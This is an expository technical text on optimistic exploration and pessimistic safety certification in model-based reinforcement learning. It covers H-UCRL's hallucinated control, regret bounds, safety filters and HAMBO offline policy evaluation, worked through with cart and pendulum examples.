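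In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) used four simulated control tasks to study models that predict compressed codes of camera images. Some imagined runs drifted back towards familiar codes, where the ensemble agreed again, although the difference from the real system remained large. The models could then overestimate the return. To detect this, a practitioner can replay recorded actions in the model and check whether σ falls while the distance from the recorded run grows.

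### The first policy

Before the first episode, the set is as wide as the prior allows. Vignola and colleagues' version contains every function within B·√k(z, z) of μ₀(z). If the set includes both asphalt and ice, with no limit on how slippery the ice can be, every policy that moves the car may crash in some plausible model. All three main works on this problem therefore assume a safe start, but they state this assumption differently.

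As and colleagues assume a non-empty initial set of policies that satisfy the budget under the true dynamics. The agent does not have to be able to verify this with its model, so the designer has to know it from a simulator or demonstrations. Wendl and colleagues assume one cautious policy that satisfies the budget under every model in an initial set of models, which they obtain from earlier data or a simulator with a known error bound. They also place a condition on the policy's cost from other states. Vignola and colleagues add a margin Δ > 0, so that the policy's cost is at most d − Δ under every initial model. Their algorithm checks only a finite sample of models, and the margin allows for the difference between f and the nearest sampled model.

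Suppose the budget is 1 and a fast braking policy has a cost of 0 on asphalt and 10 on ice. If the road is asphalt, the policy meets As and colleagues' assumption, but it fails the other two assumptions as long as ice is plausible. A slower policy with a worst-case cost of 0.9 would stay within the budget under every initial model, as Wendl and colleagues require, but it would not meet Vignola and colleagues' condition with Δ = 0.2.

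Requiring safety under all initial models is a stronger assumption, but the designer can check it against the models without knowing f. A policy that is safe under all of them at the start remains so, because the agent only ever removes models from the set. A larger B makes the set more likely to contain f, but also makes it less likely that any starting policy is safe under the whole set.

### How the set fails, and what appears in the logs

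The agent can detect that B is too small from its prediction errors, but it has to record each prediction before refitting the model, since refitting pulls the mean towards the new data. If errors exceed βσ more often than noise can explain, then B, the kernel or the noise level is wrong. A second check is possible if the agent keeps only the models that fit the bands of all episodes so far, as in As et al. and Wendl et al. If the bands from two episodes do not overlap at some state and action, no function satisfies both, so at least one band has excluded f. A B that is too large produces no such errors, but the agent keeps running its starting policy because it cannot certify any other.

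Errors that all ensemble members share show up as large errors where σ is small. In the robot model that Singh tested, the five members had 89 per cent of their parameters in common, so their predictions could differ only through their small final layers. Singh also trained new ensembles and found that their squared one-step error was 7.6 times what the spread implied with shared parameters and 2.6 times with five separately trained networks, although this comparison used only four test trajectories. Separate training helps but does not remove errors that all the networks make. Rescaling σ cannot fix cases where the members make the same wrong prediction, because any moderate multiple of a σ near zero is still near zero.

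A model can also lose its calibration because the agent's behaviour changes. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, calibrated a fixed model of a robot arm mainly on small movements and tested it mainly on large ones. Bands meant to cover 90 per cent of outcomes covered 55 per cent. Giving more weight to the calibration data that resembled the new movements restored coverage to 91 per cent, but reduced the effective number of calibration points from 500 to 73. This works only if the old data include some of the new behaviour. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) illustrates the same limit with a car model tuned for normal driving. Calibration can show that the model predicts less accurately on ice only if the car has already driven over some.

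If the system itself changes, for example because the tyres wear or the track freezes, errors rise even at states and actions that the model used to predict well, whereas a change of policy alone causes errors only at unfamiliar ones. New data correct the errors from a policy change, but after a change in the system the old data are misleading, and σ remains small wherever the agent collected them. The problem is worse if the agent discards models permanently, because a model of the icy road that it ruled out in summer cannot return to the set in winter, however much new data it collects.

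## Rewriting the choice of model as an extra action

Optimistic exploration requires searching jointly for the policy π and the model f̃ in the calibrated plausible set that maximise J(π, f̃). This search is difficult because f̃ is a whole function. However, the set only confines the next state to a band at each state and action, so the choice at one input does not restrict the choice at another. Curi and colleagues used this independence to let the planner choose the model step by step, as it chooses actions.

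### The derivation

Suppose the state has p components and the action has q. A model f̃ belongs to the plausible set if, for every component i and at every state and action,

|f̃ᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s, a)| ≤ β·σᵢ(s, a)

Now take any function η that assigns p numbers between −1 and 1 to each state and action, and define

f̃(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β·σ(s, a)·η(s, a)

where the multiplication is component by component. The functions of this form are exactly the plausible models, which takes two short steps to prove.

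1. Every η gives a plausible model. The distance between f̃ᵢ and μᵢ is β·σᵢ·|ηᵢ|. Since |ηᵢ| is at most 1, this distance is at most β·σᵢ, so f̃ is in the set.
2. Every plausible model gives an η. Where σᵢ(s, a) > 0, let ηᵢ(s, a) = (f̃ᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s, a)) / (β·σᵢ(s, a)). The numerator is no larger than the denominator in absolute value, so ηᵢ lies between −1 and 1. Where σᵢ(s, a) = 0, the band has no width, so f̃ᵢ equals μᵢ and ηᵢ = 0 will do.

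The agent can therefore search over η instead of f̃ without gaining or losing any models:

maximise J(π, μ + β·σ·η) over policies π and over functions η with values in [−1, 1]^p

If the model is calibrated, one of these functions η reproduces the true dynamics f.

Curi and colleagues call η a hallucinated control, because the agent plans as if it could steer the system within the limits of its uncertainty. They compare the rewriting to the reparameterisation trick, which writes a random number with mean m and standard deviation v as m + v·ε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But the planner chooses η instead of sampling it at random.

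The second step works because the planner may choose η separately at every input, but this also means that an optimistic plan may rely on a model that no physical system resembles. The band contains functions that jump between neighbouring states, although the proof that a Gaussian process is calibrated assumes that f is much more regular. The band also treats the components of the state independently, so for a car, η can push the position forward without changing the speed.

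### A cart and a wall

A cart moves along a straight track. The state s is its position and the action a, between −1 and 1, is a push. The model has μ(s, a) = s + a and σ(s, a) = 0.1·|a|, so the agent is less certain about harder pushes, and β = 2. There is no noise. The cart starts at position 0 and moves for two steps, and the reward is its final position. A wall stands at position 2.

The plausible models are

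f̃(s, a) = s + a + 0.2·|a|·η(s, a)

so a full push moves the cart by anything from 0.8 to 1.2. If the agent pushes with a = 1 twice, the cart ends at 2.0 in the mean model. With η = +1 at both steps it ends at 2.4, and with η = −1 it ends at 1.6.

Suppose the true dynamics are f(s, a) = s + 1.1·a. The formula from the second step of the proof gives η = 0.5 for any push to the right and η = −0.5 for any push to the left. Two full pushes to the right then take the cart to 2.2, between the two extremes.

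The optimistic planner chooses four numbers, a and η for each of the two steps. The imagined return is highest, at 2.4, when all four are 1. In this imagined run, the cart ends 0.4 beyond the wall. The reward does not depend on the wall, so crossing it does not lower the return.

### From a function to a second policy

So far, η is a function of both the state and the action, which is no easier to search over than f̃. But a deterministic policy takes a single action π(s) in each state, so its return depends on the model only at the pairs (s, π(s)). The planner therefore needs only the values η(s, π(s)), which depend on the state alone and can be written as η(s).

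This makes η a second policy. Like π, it is a rule that picks some numbers in each state, and a designer can represent it with the same kind of neural network. (If π chooses its actions at random, η needs the chosen action as an input as well, or it cannot represent every plausible model.)

A neural network can only represent fairly smooth functions, whereas the proof allows any η. Curi and colleagues show that smooth functions can reproduce the true dynamics as long as σ stays above a positive minimum. As σ shrinks, η may have to change more abruptly. In the cart example, σ is zero at a = 0, and the η that reproduces f jumps there from −0.5 to 0.5. Such jumps should do little harm in practice, because η has almost no effect on the system where σ is close to zero.

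A planner can also skip the second policy and choose η directly at each step of an imagined run. It may then pick different next states on two visits to the same state, which no single function would do, so the imagined return can exceed the maximum over the plausible set. It is still an upper bound on the policy's return under any plausible model, so the plan remains optimistic.

### One simulator with a longer action

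The planner now has one ordinary simulator:

s′ = μ(s, a) + β·σ(s, a)·η + ω

The action in this simulator is the pair (a, η), with q + p components instead of q. The reward depends only on s and a, so it doesn't penalise any choice of the imagined part, η, and only σ limits η's effect. For a system with four state variables and one action variable, even a crude grid gave 2^100,000 candidate functions. An optimistic plan for a run of 50 steps has 50 × (1 + 4) = 250 numbers.

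However, the extra components give the planner a much larger action to choose. Half-Cheetah, a standard test in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, has 17 state variables and 6 action variables. The planner's action therefore grows from 6 components to 23, 17 of which choose the model rather than control the robot.

Any standard planner can work with this simulator. Methods based on policy search train π and η before the run:

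```
given: μ, σ, β, the reward r, policies π and η

repeat until π and η stop improving:
    s ← a starting state
    for each of H steps:
        a  ← π(s)
        e  ← η(s)                     p numbers between −1 and 1
        s′ ← μ(s, a) + β·σ(s, a)·e + simulated noise
        store s, (a, e), r(s, a), s′
        s  ← s′
    change π and η together so that the sum of rewards rises

run π on the real system for H steps, without η
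add the observed transitions to the data and refit μ and σ
```

Any existing reinforcement learning algorithm can be used for the line that changes π and η. Curi and colleagues describe three options. The first gives the simulated transitions to a model-free algorithm, which treats them as real data and never uses the model itself. The second differentiates the sum of rewards through the whole simulated run, which tends to give noisy gradients over long runs. The third uses simulated runs only to improve a critic's estimates, so errors in the model affect it less, but it also makes less use of the model.

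The first option needs a small adjustment if the algorithm also trains on real transitions. These have no imagined action, so Curi and colleagues use random numbers in its place.

Online planning, also known as model predictive control, chooses the next action during the run itself:

```
at each step of the real run:
    observe the state s
    repeat a few times:
        draw many sequences (a₀, e₀), (a₁, e₁), ... over a short window
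        simulate each sequence from s, using s′ = μ + β·σ·e + noise
        score it by its rewards plus the estimated value of its last state
        keep the best sequences and draw the next ones near them
    execute a₀ from the best sequence and discard the rest
```

In both versions, the agent executes only the real action. The real system has no input for η, so its next state may differ from the one the planner predicted. An online planner observes that state and replans from it, so the model's errors accumulate only over a short window. However, Curi and colleagues found online planning too slow for real-time control. A trained policy responds quickly but inherits any errors in the model and the critic. Their algorithm combines the two approaches. It first trains π, η and a critic. The online planner then starts its search from the actions these policies output and uses the critic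 to estimate the value of the state at the end of its window.

### Where the method came from

The optimistic search over policies and models predates the idea of rewriting the choice of model as an extra action. In 2010, Jaksch and colleagues published upper-confidence reinforcement learning (UCRL), an algorithm for environments with a small number of states and actions. Later theoretical work extended the idea to continuous states, but its algorithm was impossible to implement.

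An earlier, heuristic version of this approach came from robotics. *Optimism-driven exploration for nonlinear systems* (Moldovan, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for systems without noise. Curi and colleagues say they built on this strategy. They describe it as implementable but computationally demanding, since it used online planning with linear models and was far too slow to run in real time. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Parametrized Physical Models and Optimism-Driven Exploration* (Xie, Patil and colleagues, 2015), from a Berkeley group with several of the same members, also applied optimism to robots. It derived the model's features from the number of links in the robot and how they connect, so a simple least-squares fit was enough to learn the dynamics.

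Curi and colleagues named their algorithm H-UCRL, for hallucinated UCRL. They extended the heuristic to noisy systems and to any calibrated model, including neural networks. They also made it work with policy search and proved a bound on how much reward the agent loses while it learns.

### What optimism added in experiments

If the return an optimistic agent imagines is achievable, the agent collects it. If not, the real run has to differ from the imagined one. This can happen only where σ is large, so the agent gains data about a place it knew little about. An agent that averages over its uncertainty lacks this mechanism. Curi and colleagues demonstrate this with a single-step problem, in which averaging amounts to following the mean prediction. The agent repeats the first action that does better than it expected, even when a much better one is available.

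Their main experiment was the pendulum task in which averaging fails once the motor penalty is high enough. They compared H-UCRL with averaging and Thompson sampling at three levels of this penalty. With no penalty, all three strategies learned to swing the pendulum up. At a penalty of 0.1, averaging succeeded only in some runs, and at 0.2 only H-UCRL succeeded reliably. This pattern held for Gaussian processes and two kinds of ensemble. H-UCRL had already found an imagined route to the upright position in the first episode, before it could get there on the real system.

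Results were similar for a pole on a cart. At a penalty of 0.2, H-UCRL had learned to swing the pole up after five episodes, whereas Thompson sampling learned to do so in only one run, after the 35th episode. On Half-Cheetah, H-UCRL learned faster than both alternatives at every penalty, including zero, over 250 episodes and five random seeds. Its advantage was largest at the highest penalty, where the other two got stuck with poor gaits.

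Optimism made no difference in two simulated robot-arm tasks, reaching for a target and pushing an object. The reward in these tasks rises steadily as the arm approaches its goal, which guides even a cautious agent. When Curi and colleagues changed the reaching task to give reward only close to the target, H-UCRL did better again. Its benefit seems to depend on whether the agent has to accept some loss before it finds any reward.

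### Why Thompson sampling did worse

The poor results of Thompson sampling surprised Curi and colleagues, because in theory it explores well. They approximated it by picking one member of an ensemble of five networks at the start of each episode and planning in that network alone. They then tested several explanations for its failure on the pendulum:

- The networks might agree too closely to encourage exploration. But the uncertainty along simulated runs was at least as large as for H-UCRL.
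- Five networks might be too few. With a penalty of 0.1, ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 networks each succeeded in one run out of five. At 0.2, no size succeeded.
- The random weighting of the training data might make individual networks inconsistent over long runs. Training without it changed little.
- Ensembles might be a poor substitute for sampling from a Gaussian process. Two closer approximations also failed at every penalty above zero, although optimistic planning succeeded with the same models.

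The most informative test used models saved during an H-UCRL run. After the first episode, optimistic planning could always find a swing-up in the imagined system, while the best plan in any single network earned no reward. At a penalty of 0.1, a swing-up was possible in at least one network after ten episodes, so the optimiser could find one when it existed.

Curi and colleagues conclude that the ensemble describes the uncertainty about one step well enough, but contains too few distinct runs. One network's predictions may be favourable near the bottom of the swing and another's near the top. H-UCRL can use the favourable prediction at each step, whereas Thompson sampling must keep the same network throughout. They estimate that if B members cover one step adequately, B^H are needed to cover H steps. With five members and ten steps, that is nearly ten million. The explanation fits the results,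 but it also points to a weakness of H-UCRL, because a run that combines the most favourable predictions of several models may be impossible in every one of them.

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* makes this objection, calling the problem infeasible optimism. The states that η selects may have high predicted rewards but be unreachable. Its algorithm, HOT-GP, uses a Gaussian process that predicts the next state and the reward jointly. It draws a reward from the upper part of the predicted range, then moves to the next state that the model expects given that reward. The correlations in the model therefore limit the optimism. For example, the algorithm cannot assume a position further ahead than the speed allows unless the data suggest that this is possible.

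HOT-GP did better than H-UCRL in both comparisons. In one task, an agent had to visit as many valuable cells of a map as possible. H-UCRL did not reach the best level within 200,000 steps, even when it knew the true reward function. On Half-Cheetah, HOT-GP took 250,000 steps to match the final performance that a standard model-free algorithm reached after 3 million. The best runs of H-UCRL reached a return of about 6,000 in the same number of steps, well below HOT-GP.

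These results are weak evidence against the original method, because the tested version differed from it in important ways. At each simulated step, it drew five random values of η and kept the one that led to the highest reward at the next state, so it never chose η to give up immediate reward for more later. Five random points also cover little of a 17-dimensional cube, which has 131,072 corners. Most importantly, β was 0.01, so η could move the next state by at most 1 per cent of a standard deviation. With so little optimism allowed, infeasible optimism is unlikely to explain the poor results. The paper notes that it used a different model from Curi and colleagues and did not tune β for Half-Cheetah.

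*Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) mentions an extension of H-UCRL to several interacting agents and a combination of H-UCRL with models pretrained on related tasks. *SOMBRL* (2025) explores optimistically by adding a multiple of the epistemic uncertainty to the reward, so it doesn't need the imagined action η. It has its own performance guarantees, and it needed much less computation than earlier optimistic methods in its experiments, which included control from images and a test on hardware.

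### The regret bound

With π* as the best policy, the regret over N episodes is

R_N = the sum of J(π*, f) − J(πₙ, f) for n = 1 to N

If R_N grows more slowly than N, the average loss per episode approaches zero. Curi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of H-UCRL is at most a constant times

(L_σ·β)^H · √(N·H³·I_N)

L_σ is the most that σ can change per unit of distance between two inputs. I_N measures how hard the system is to learn. It is the largest total of σ² that the agent could encounter at its data points over N episodes. If the model never learned anything, I_N would grow in proportion to N and the bound would be useless. For Gaussian processes with common kernels, I_N grows more slowly because the maximum information gain limits it.

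The proof uses the planner's optimism. The true dynamics f are in the plausible set, so the planner could have chosen π* with f, and the imagined return J(πₙ, f̃ₙ) of the pair it chose must be at least J(π*, f). The regret in episode n is therefore at most J(πₙ, f̃ₙ) − J(πₙ, f), the gap between the imagined and real returns of the same policy. If the reward changes smoothly with the state, this gap is small whenever the imagined run stays close to the real one.

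The remaining question is how far apart the two runs can drift. Let d_h be the distance between them after h steps, with the same noise in both. Then

d_{h+1} ≤ 2β·σ(s_h) + (L + 2β·L_σ·c)·d_h

where s_h is the real state and σ now stands for the overall size of the uncertainty across components. The first term is the new error at this step, since the true and the imagined prediction can lie on opposite sides of the band. L is the factor by which the real system, under the policy, can stretch an existing gap. The term with L_σ appears because the band may be wider at the imagined state than at the real one, which gives η more room. The constant c allows for the policy acting differently in the two states.

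So each later step multiplies every error by L + 2β·L_σ·c. If this factor is 1.1, an error at the first step can grow about 107-fold by the end of a 50-step run and more than 12,000-fold by the end of a 100-step one. The exponent H in the bound comes from this repeated multiplication, and (L_σ·β)^H is the part that grows as the band gets wider.

The cart shows that the growth can be real and not just a product of loose inequalities. With full pushes, σ is 0.1 everywhere on the track, so η = +1 adds 0.2 per step. On a longer track without a wall, the imagined cart reaches 12 after ten steps and 24 after twenty, compared with 10 and 20 in the mean model. If the agent had collected data only near the start, the uncertainty would increase with distance from it, for example as σ = 0.1·(1 + s). The imagined cart would then reach 31 after ten steps and 224 after twenty. Setting η = +1 moves the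 cart away from the data, which widens the band for the next step, and a search for the worst case can widen it in the same way.

For long runs the bound has no practical value. With a squared exponential kernel, it contains the factor (p²(p + q)·log(pNH)) raised to the power (H + 1)/2. The pendulum task had two state variables, one action variable and 400 steps per episode, so after 100 episodes this factor alone has more than 400 digits. The actual regret could not have exceeded about 50,000, because the reward per step was at most 1 and the penalties were small. Unless σ is extremely flat, the bound shows only that, for a fixed horizon, H-UCRL eventually performs almost as well as the best policy.

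The bound contains the steepness of σ raised to the power of H, so it would fail if σ became steeper as data accumulated. Earlier results did not rule this out, so Curi and colleagues had to prove that for a Gaussian process the steepness has a limit that does not depend on the amount of data. They also show that an agent that knew in advance how steeply the dynamics can change would have a much better bound, in which a square root of β replaces the power of H. That bound matches the one for the earlier theoretical algorithm, which nobody could implement, and they regard the difference as the trade-off for a practical algorithm.

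### Why a standard planner is enough

The imagined action turns the search over models into a planning problem, but the problem is easy for a standard planner only because π and η have the same goal. Both maximise J, so

max over π of (max over η of J) = max over pairs (π, η) of J

A standard planner can treat the right-hand side as an ordinary task and improve π first, η first, or both at once. In the cart example, a small increase in either push raises the final position whatever η is, and an increase in η raises it for any push other than zero. Improving π never makes η worse, or the reverse, so the planner can improve the four numbers in any order and still reach 2.4.

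In larger problems the planner can still get stuck at a local optimum, as any standard planner can, whereas the regret bound assumes that it finds the true maximum. If the planner misses the best η, it underestimates the achievable reward and the agent explores too little. The same failure would be dangerous if an opponent chose η to maximise cost, because the policy would then appear safer than it is.

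## Checking whether a given policy is safe

An optimistic planner chooses η to raise the reward. To check a policy for safety, a designer can hold the policy π fixed and let η raise the cost instead. The highest cost return that η can reach is the pessimistic cost:

C⁺(π) = max C(π, μ + β·σ·η) over functions η with values in [−1, 1]^p

With a calibrated model, a policy with C⁺(π) ≤ d satisfies the budget with probability at least 1 − δ.

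Since π does not change during the check, it becomes part of the simulator:

s′ = μ(s, π(s)) + β·σ(s, π(s))·η(s) + ω

With the policy fixed, the only action left to choose is η, and the reward at each step is the cost. As Curi points out, this is a standard reinforcement learning problem with η as the policy, and any planner that can maximise a return can solve it. The check runs entirely in simulation, so the agent can reject a dangerous policy without trying it.

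For the cart, let the cost be the final position and the budget be 2, where the wall is. The policy makes two full pushes. With η = +1 at both steps, the cart ends at 2.4, so the check rejects the policy. The policy would be safe if each push moved the cart by only 0.9, but the agent's data cannot rule out stronger pushes. If each push moved it by 1.1, the cart would end at 2.2 and hit the wall.

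### From unsafe states to a limit on summed cost

A budget limits the average cost of a run, but many safety requirements apply to individual states. For example, a car must never leave the road. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) expresses such requirements as limits on summed cost, so that the same check can handle them. It calls a policy K-step δ-safe from a state s if a run that starts at s stays in the safe states for K steps with probability at least 1 − δ. K must be finite because unbounded noise will eventually push almost any system out of a bounded safe region.

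The obvious cost function is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, the cost return is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at least as large as the probability of at least one unsafe step. A policy whose cost return over K steps is at most 0.05 is therefore K-step 0.05-safe.

But Curi and colleagues use an endless run with a discount factor γ, which gives late violations very little weight. In their experiments γ is 0.99 and an episode has 1,000 steps, so a violation at the last step counts for about 0.00004. Guaranteeing 0.05-safety over the whole episode this way would require a discounted cost below about two millionths, which is far too small for a learned critic to estimate. This cost also gives η no learning signal until a simulated run enters an unsafe state.

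Curi and colleagues therefore allow graded costs, which rise as the system approaches danger. In one of their tasks, an aircraft's pitch angle must not exceed zero, and the cost is the angle itself. In another, Half-Cheetah must keep its speed below 2, and the cost is a running average of the speed minus 2. These costs create a problem because they are negative while the system is safe.

### Why negative costs require a tighter threshold

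Let V(s) be the discounted cost return of π from state s, and suppose every unsafe state has a cost of at least ĉ. A state with V(s) below ĉ may still be unsafe, because negative costs later in the run can offset its cost.

Suppose the cart's cost is its distance past the wall at position 2. In front of the wall the cost is negative, but never below −0.1. Unsafe positions therefore have a cost above ĉ = 0. The policy moves the cart to about 1.8 in one step and keeps it there, always short of 1.9, so it collects −0.1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, a cart that starts at 2.3, well past the wall, has

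V = 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = −0.6

This is below 0, so the natural threshold would accept the starting position as safe.

The first lemma in the paper corrects the threshold. Let C_min be the lowest value of V at any state. By the Bellman equation, V at an unsafe state is a current cost of at least ĉ plus a discounted later part of at least γ·C_min. Every unsafe state therefore has a V of at least

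ξ̄ = ĉ + γ·C_min

and any state with V(s) < ξ̄ must be safe. For the cart, C_min is −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, so ξ̄ is −0.9 and the lemma no longer accepts the position 2.3.

The designer can use a lower bound in place of the exact C_min. If no cost is below c_low, C_min is at least c_low/(1 − γ), and using this bound can only make the threshold stricter. The lemma then amounts to subtracting c_low from every cost, so that none is negative, and passing a state if its whole discounted sum is smaller than the least cost of one unsafe step.

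### The drift condition

The threshold shows only that the current state is safe. For the system to stay safe, V must also tend to fall during the run. The main theorem requires that, at every safe state,

E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s) − α(V(s) − C_min)

where α is zero at zero and increases from there. The further V is above its minimum, the more it must fall on average. V plays the same role here as the energy-like Lyapunov function in the early pendulum method, except that noise may raise it in a single step.

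Markov's inequality then gives an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set, because it limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. Suppose a noisier system has the same C_min of −1 and the same threshold of −0.9, and the expected V after the next step is −0.99. V is then 0.01 above its minimum on average, and must be 0.1 above its minimum to reach the threshold. The probability of this is at most 0.01/0.1, or 10 per cent.

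Curi and colleagues extend the argument to K steps using nested sets, each with a lower limit on V than the one around it. They bound the probability of moving between these sets in one step, treat leaving the outermost set as permanent, and raise the resulting matrix to the Kth power. If a run must start with V at most ξ, a smaller ξ makes a violation less likely because it leaves more room below the threshold.

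There is a shorter argument. The expected value of V never rises while the system is safe, so Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's to whole runs, says that the chance of ever reaching the threshold is at most

(V(s₀) − C_min) / (ξ̄ − C_min)

A run that starts at −0.99 again has at most a 10 per cent chance of leaving, regardless of the number of steps.

That result is possible because the drift condition rules out unlimited noise, which should make lasting safety impossible. At a state where V equals C_min, the condition requires the expected V of the next state to be at most C_min. V can never be lower than C_min, so noise must not raise it at all from there. Gaussian noise can push a system anywhere, so it breaks the condition unless V is the same almost everywhere. The cart with small, bounded noise satisfies the condition because every position up to 1.9 has the same minimal V.

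The condition also excludes the 0/1 cost. Combined with the Bellman equation, it becomes

(1 − γ)·V(s) + γ·α(V(s) − C_min) ≤ c(s)

At a safe state the 0/1 cost is zero and V cannot be negative, so V must be zero at every safe state. This means the policy must already be certain never to enter an unsafe state. The theorem is therefore useful only for graded costs, and even then someone has to show that the drift condition holds. Curi and colleagues cite classes of systems for which it does, but a low cost return from a planner is not enough to show this.

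When the dynamics are uncertain, the pessimistic cost from each state, V⁺(s), takes the place of V(s). The drift condition must then hold for the worst η:

max E[V⁺(s′)] ≤ V⁺(s) − α(V⁺(s) − C_min) over η in [−1, 1]^p

If the model is calibrated, V⁺ is never below V, so a low V⁺ implies a low V. However, the band may miss f, or the noise may push the system out of the safe set. If each has a probability of at most 0.05, the probability that at least one happens is at most 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0975. With σ = 0 everywhere, the result reduces to the theorem for known dynamics.

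### Judging a policy from recorded data

The same reparameterisation can be used before any learning starts, when a designer has recordings of a human expert or an older controller and wants to know whether a new policy is good enough to deploy. In *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation*, Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2023) look for a lower bound on the new policy's return that holds with high probability. Their method, HAMBO, fits a model to the recordings and chooses η to minimise the reward return. This is equivalent to maximising a cost, and they note that the method can also check safety constraints individually.

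In one example, a point moves across a plane from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), around a danger zone of radius 1 centred on the origin. Each policy moves the point straight to an intermediate goal (0, y) and then straight to the target, which is safe only if y is above 1.155 or below −1.155. The data came from a noisy version of the policy with y = 1.6, and the task was to evaluate the policy with y = 1.1. This policy passes 0.96 from the centre, so it enters the danger zone by only 0.04. When the simulation used the mean prediction, the path missed the zone and the policy looked safe. HAMBO's η pushed the simulated path into the zone, which showed that the policy was unsafe.

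The lower bound is valid whenever the model is calibrated, even if the new policy visits states and actions that the recordings never cover, though it may then be very loose. Rothfuss and colleagues prove that the gap between the bound and the true return is at most a constant times the average σ along the new policy's real runs, but the constant grows exponentially with the horizon because errors compound. For Gaussian processes with a sufficiently smooth kernel, the gap shrinks to zero as data accumulate if the recorded policy visits all the states and actions that the new one does.

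Tests with Gaussian processes on a simple navigation task and a pendulum matched the theory. In the navigation task with fewer than about 150 data points, η sometimes moved the policy out of the region with data, where the band was even wider, and the bound was far below the true return. With more data, the bound came close to the true return.

For larger problems, Rothfuss and colleagues used five neural networks and tested three versions of HAMBO:

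- The continuous version chooses η within the band, as in the equations above.
- The stepwise version picks one of the five networks at each step.
- The committed version has to keep the same network for the whole run, so its bound is simply the lowest of the five returns.

On the pendulum, Half-Cheetah and Hopper (a one-legged robot), the stepwise, committed and continuous versions all gave valid lower bounds in every test across five random seeds. Simulations without η often overestimated the return, especially for Hopper. The continuous version was tightest on the pendulum, and the committed version did better than the stepwise one on the two robots. Longer horizons loosened the bounds, though much less than the theorem allows. On a 400-step pendulum task, the stepwise and committed bounds were so low that they fell outside the plotted range.

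These results are encouraging because there is no proof that recalibrated networks are calibrated. However, the published formula for the continuous version multiplies η by the variance σ², not by the standard deviation σ. This may be a misprint, but before any recalibration, an implementation that follows it would have a band ten times too narrow wherever σ is 0.1.

### False approvals: when the search misses the worst case

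The proof that the pessimistic cost is an upper bound assumes that η is the true maximiser. In practice, a learning algorithm searches for η and may stop before reaching the maximum. For the continuous version, the HAMBO supplement uses a standard algorithm that alternates between 1,000 simulated episodes and 1,000 updates until it converges, then estimates the return from 10,000 further runs. Those runs make the sampling error small, but they do not correct the error from a suboptimal η.

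Any η̂ that a search returns satisfies

C(π, μ + β·σ·η̂) ≤ C⁺(π)

so the search gives a lower bound on the pessimistic cost, while the certificate needs an upper bound. In the cart example, a search that never moves away from η = 0 reports a final position of 2.0, exactly the budget, and approves the policy. The true bound is 2.4. In optimistic exploration the same failure only costs efficiency, but here it voids the certificate.

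The final position rises steadily with η, so almost any method would find the maximum. A 0/1 cost makes the search much harder. Suppose the wall is moved to 2.3 and the cost is 1 if the cart passes it and 0 otherwise. Small changes around η = 0 then have no effect on the cost, so a gradient method starting there gets a zero gradient and doesn't move. Random values of η, drawn separately for each step, take the cart past the wall about 3 per cent of the time. With twenty pushes and a wall at 23, the worst case still takes the cart past the wall, to 24, but random values do so only about once in 27 billion attempts.

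Curi's experiments on robust control show how much the choice of opponent can matter. To test a finished policy, he froze it and trained a new opponent against it for 200 episodes. In one task, the policy had to keep a pendulum upright while the opponent applied forces to the pole. Policies from two of the rival methods learned to do this with an opponent present during training, but then failed against the new one. These opponents acted on the real simulator, whereas η chooses errors in a model, but a policy that performs well against one η could likewise fail against another.

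HAMBO's good record is only indirect evidence of how well its search works. Rothfuss and colleagues compared the bounds with the true return, and a wide band can leave enough slack for even a mediocre η to produce a valid bound. As more data narrows the band, this slack disappears and search errors are more likely to make the bound invalid.

A practitioner has several ways to look for a missed worst case:

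- Restart the search from different values of η and keep the highest cost found. If the results differ widely, the search is unreliable.
- Use more than one kind of optimiser, such as a policy-search method and an online planner, and add some simple guesses. Constant values of +1 and −1 cost almost nothing to try, and for the cart +1 already gives the right answer.
- Solve a small version exactly and compare. With two state variables at 100 values each and five values for each component of η, a 50-step problem needs about 12.5 million evaluations. The same grid for Half-Cheetah, with its 17 state variables, would have 100^17 states.

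The first two checks can expose a bad search, but a search that passes them may still be bad, because every attempt may miss the same worst case. The gap on the small version can suggest a safety margin below the budget, but that margin may not be enough on the full problem.

A stronger check works from above. Suppose a function W satisfies, at every state,

W(s) ≥ c(s, π(s)) + γ·max E[W(s′)] over η in [−1, 1]^p

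If W is bounded, it is at least as large as V⁺ everywhere, however the designer obtained it. The designer can therefore use a trained critic as a candidate for W, and has to solve only a one-step maximisation at each state. The difficulty is that the check must cover every state, and testing a sample leaves the states in between unchecked. Covering those states requires known limits on how steeply W, the cost and the model can change.

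### False refusals: when the worst model is too strange

Even a perfect search can reject a safe policy, because the band treats each state and action separately. Suppose the cart starts at 0 and gets one full push to the right, then one full push to the left. The first push moves it to between 0.8 and 1.2. The second moves it back by anything from 0.8 to 1.2, regardless of how far the first push moved it. The final position therefore ranges from −0.4 to 0.4.

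Suppose instead that the only unknown is the actuator's strength, a constant k between 0.8 and 1.2. The first push takes the cart to k, and the second returns it to its starting point at 0, whatever the value of k. If the budget required the final position to be at most 0.3, the check would reject this policy even though it is safe for every possible k. The discrepancy grows with each round trip. After ten, the band allows a final position anywhere from −4 to 4.

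The worst model in the band has a strength of 1.2 to the right and 0.8 to the left. A faulty motor might behave like this, so the refusal is false only if the engineer knows that the strength is the same in both directions. The band cannot represent that knowledge or the Gaussian process's smoothness assumption.

Researchers call this property rectangularity. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines it for finite numbers of states and actions. Each state-action pair has its own set of possible transitions, and the set of models is the Cartesian product of these sets, so every combination of choices is allowed.

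Rectangularity causes false refusals, but it also makes the check possible. Because the choices of η at different states are independent, a Bellman equation holds for the worst case:

V⁺(s) = c(s, π(s)) + γ·max E[V⁺(s′)] over η in [−1, 1]^p

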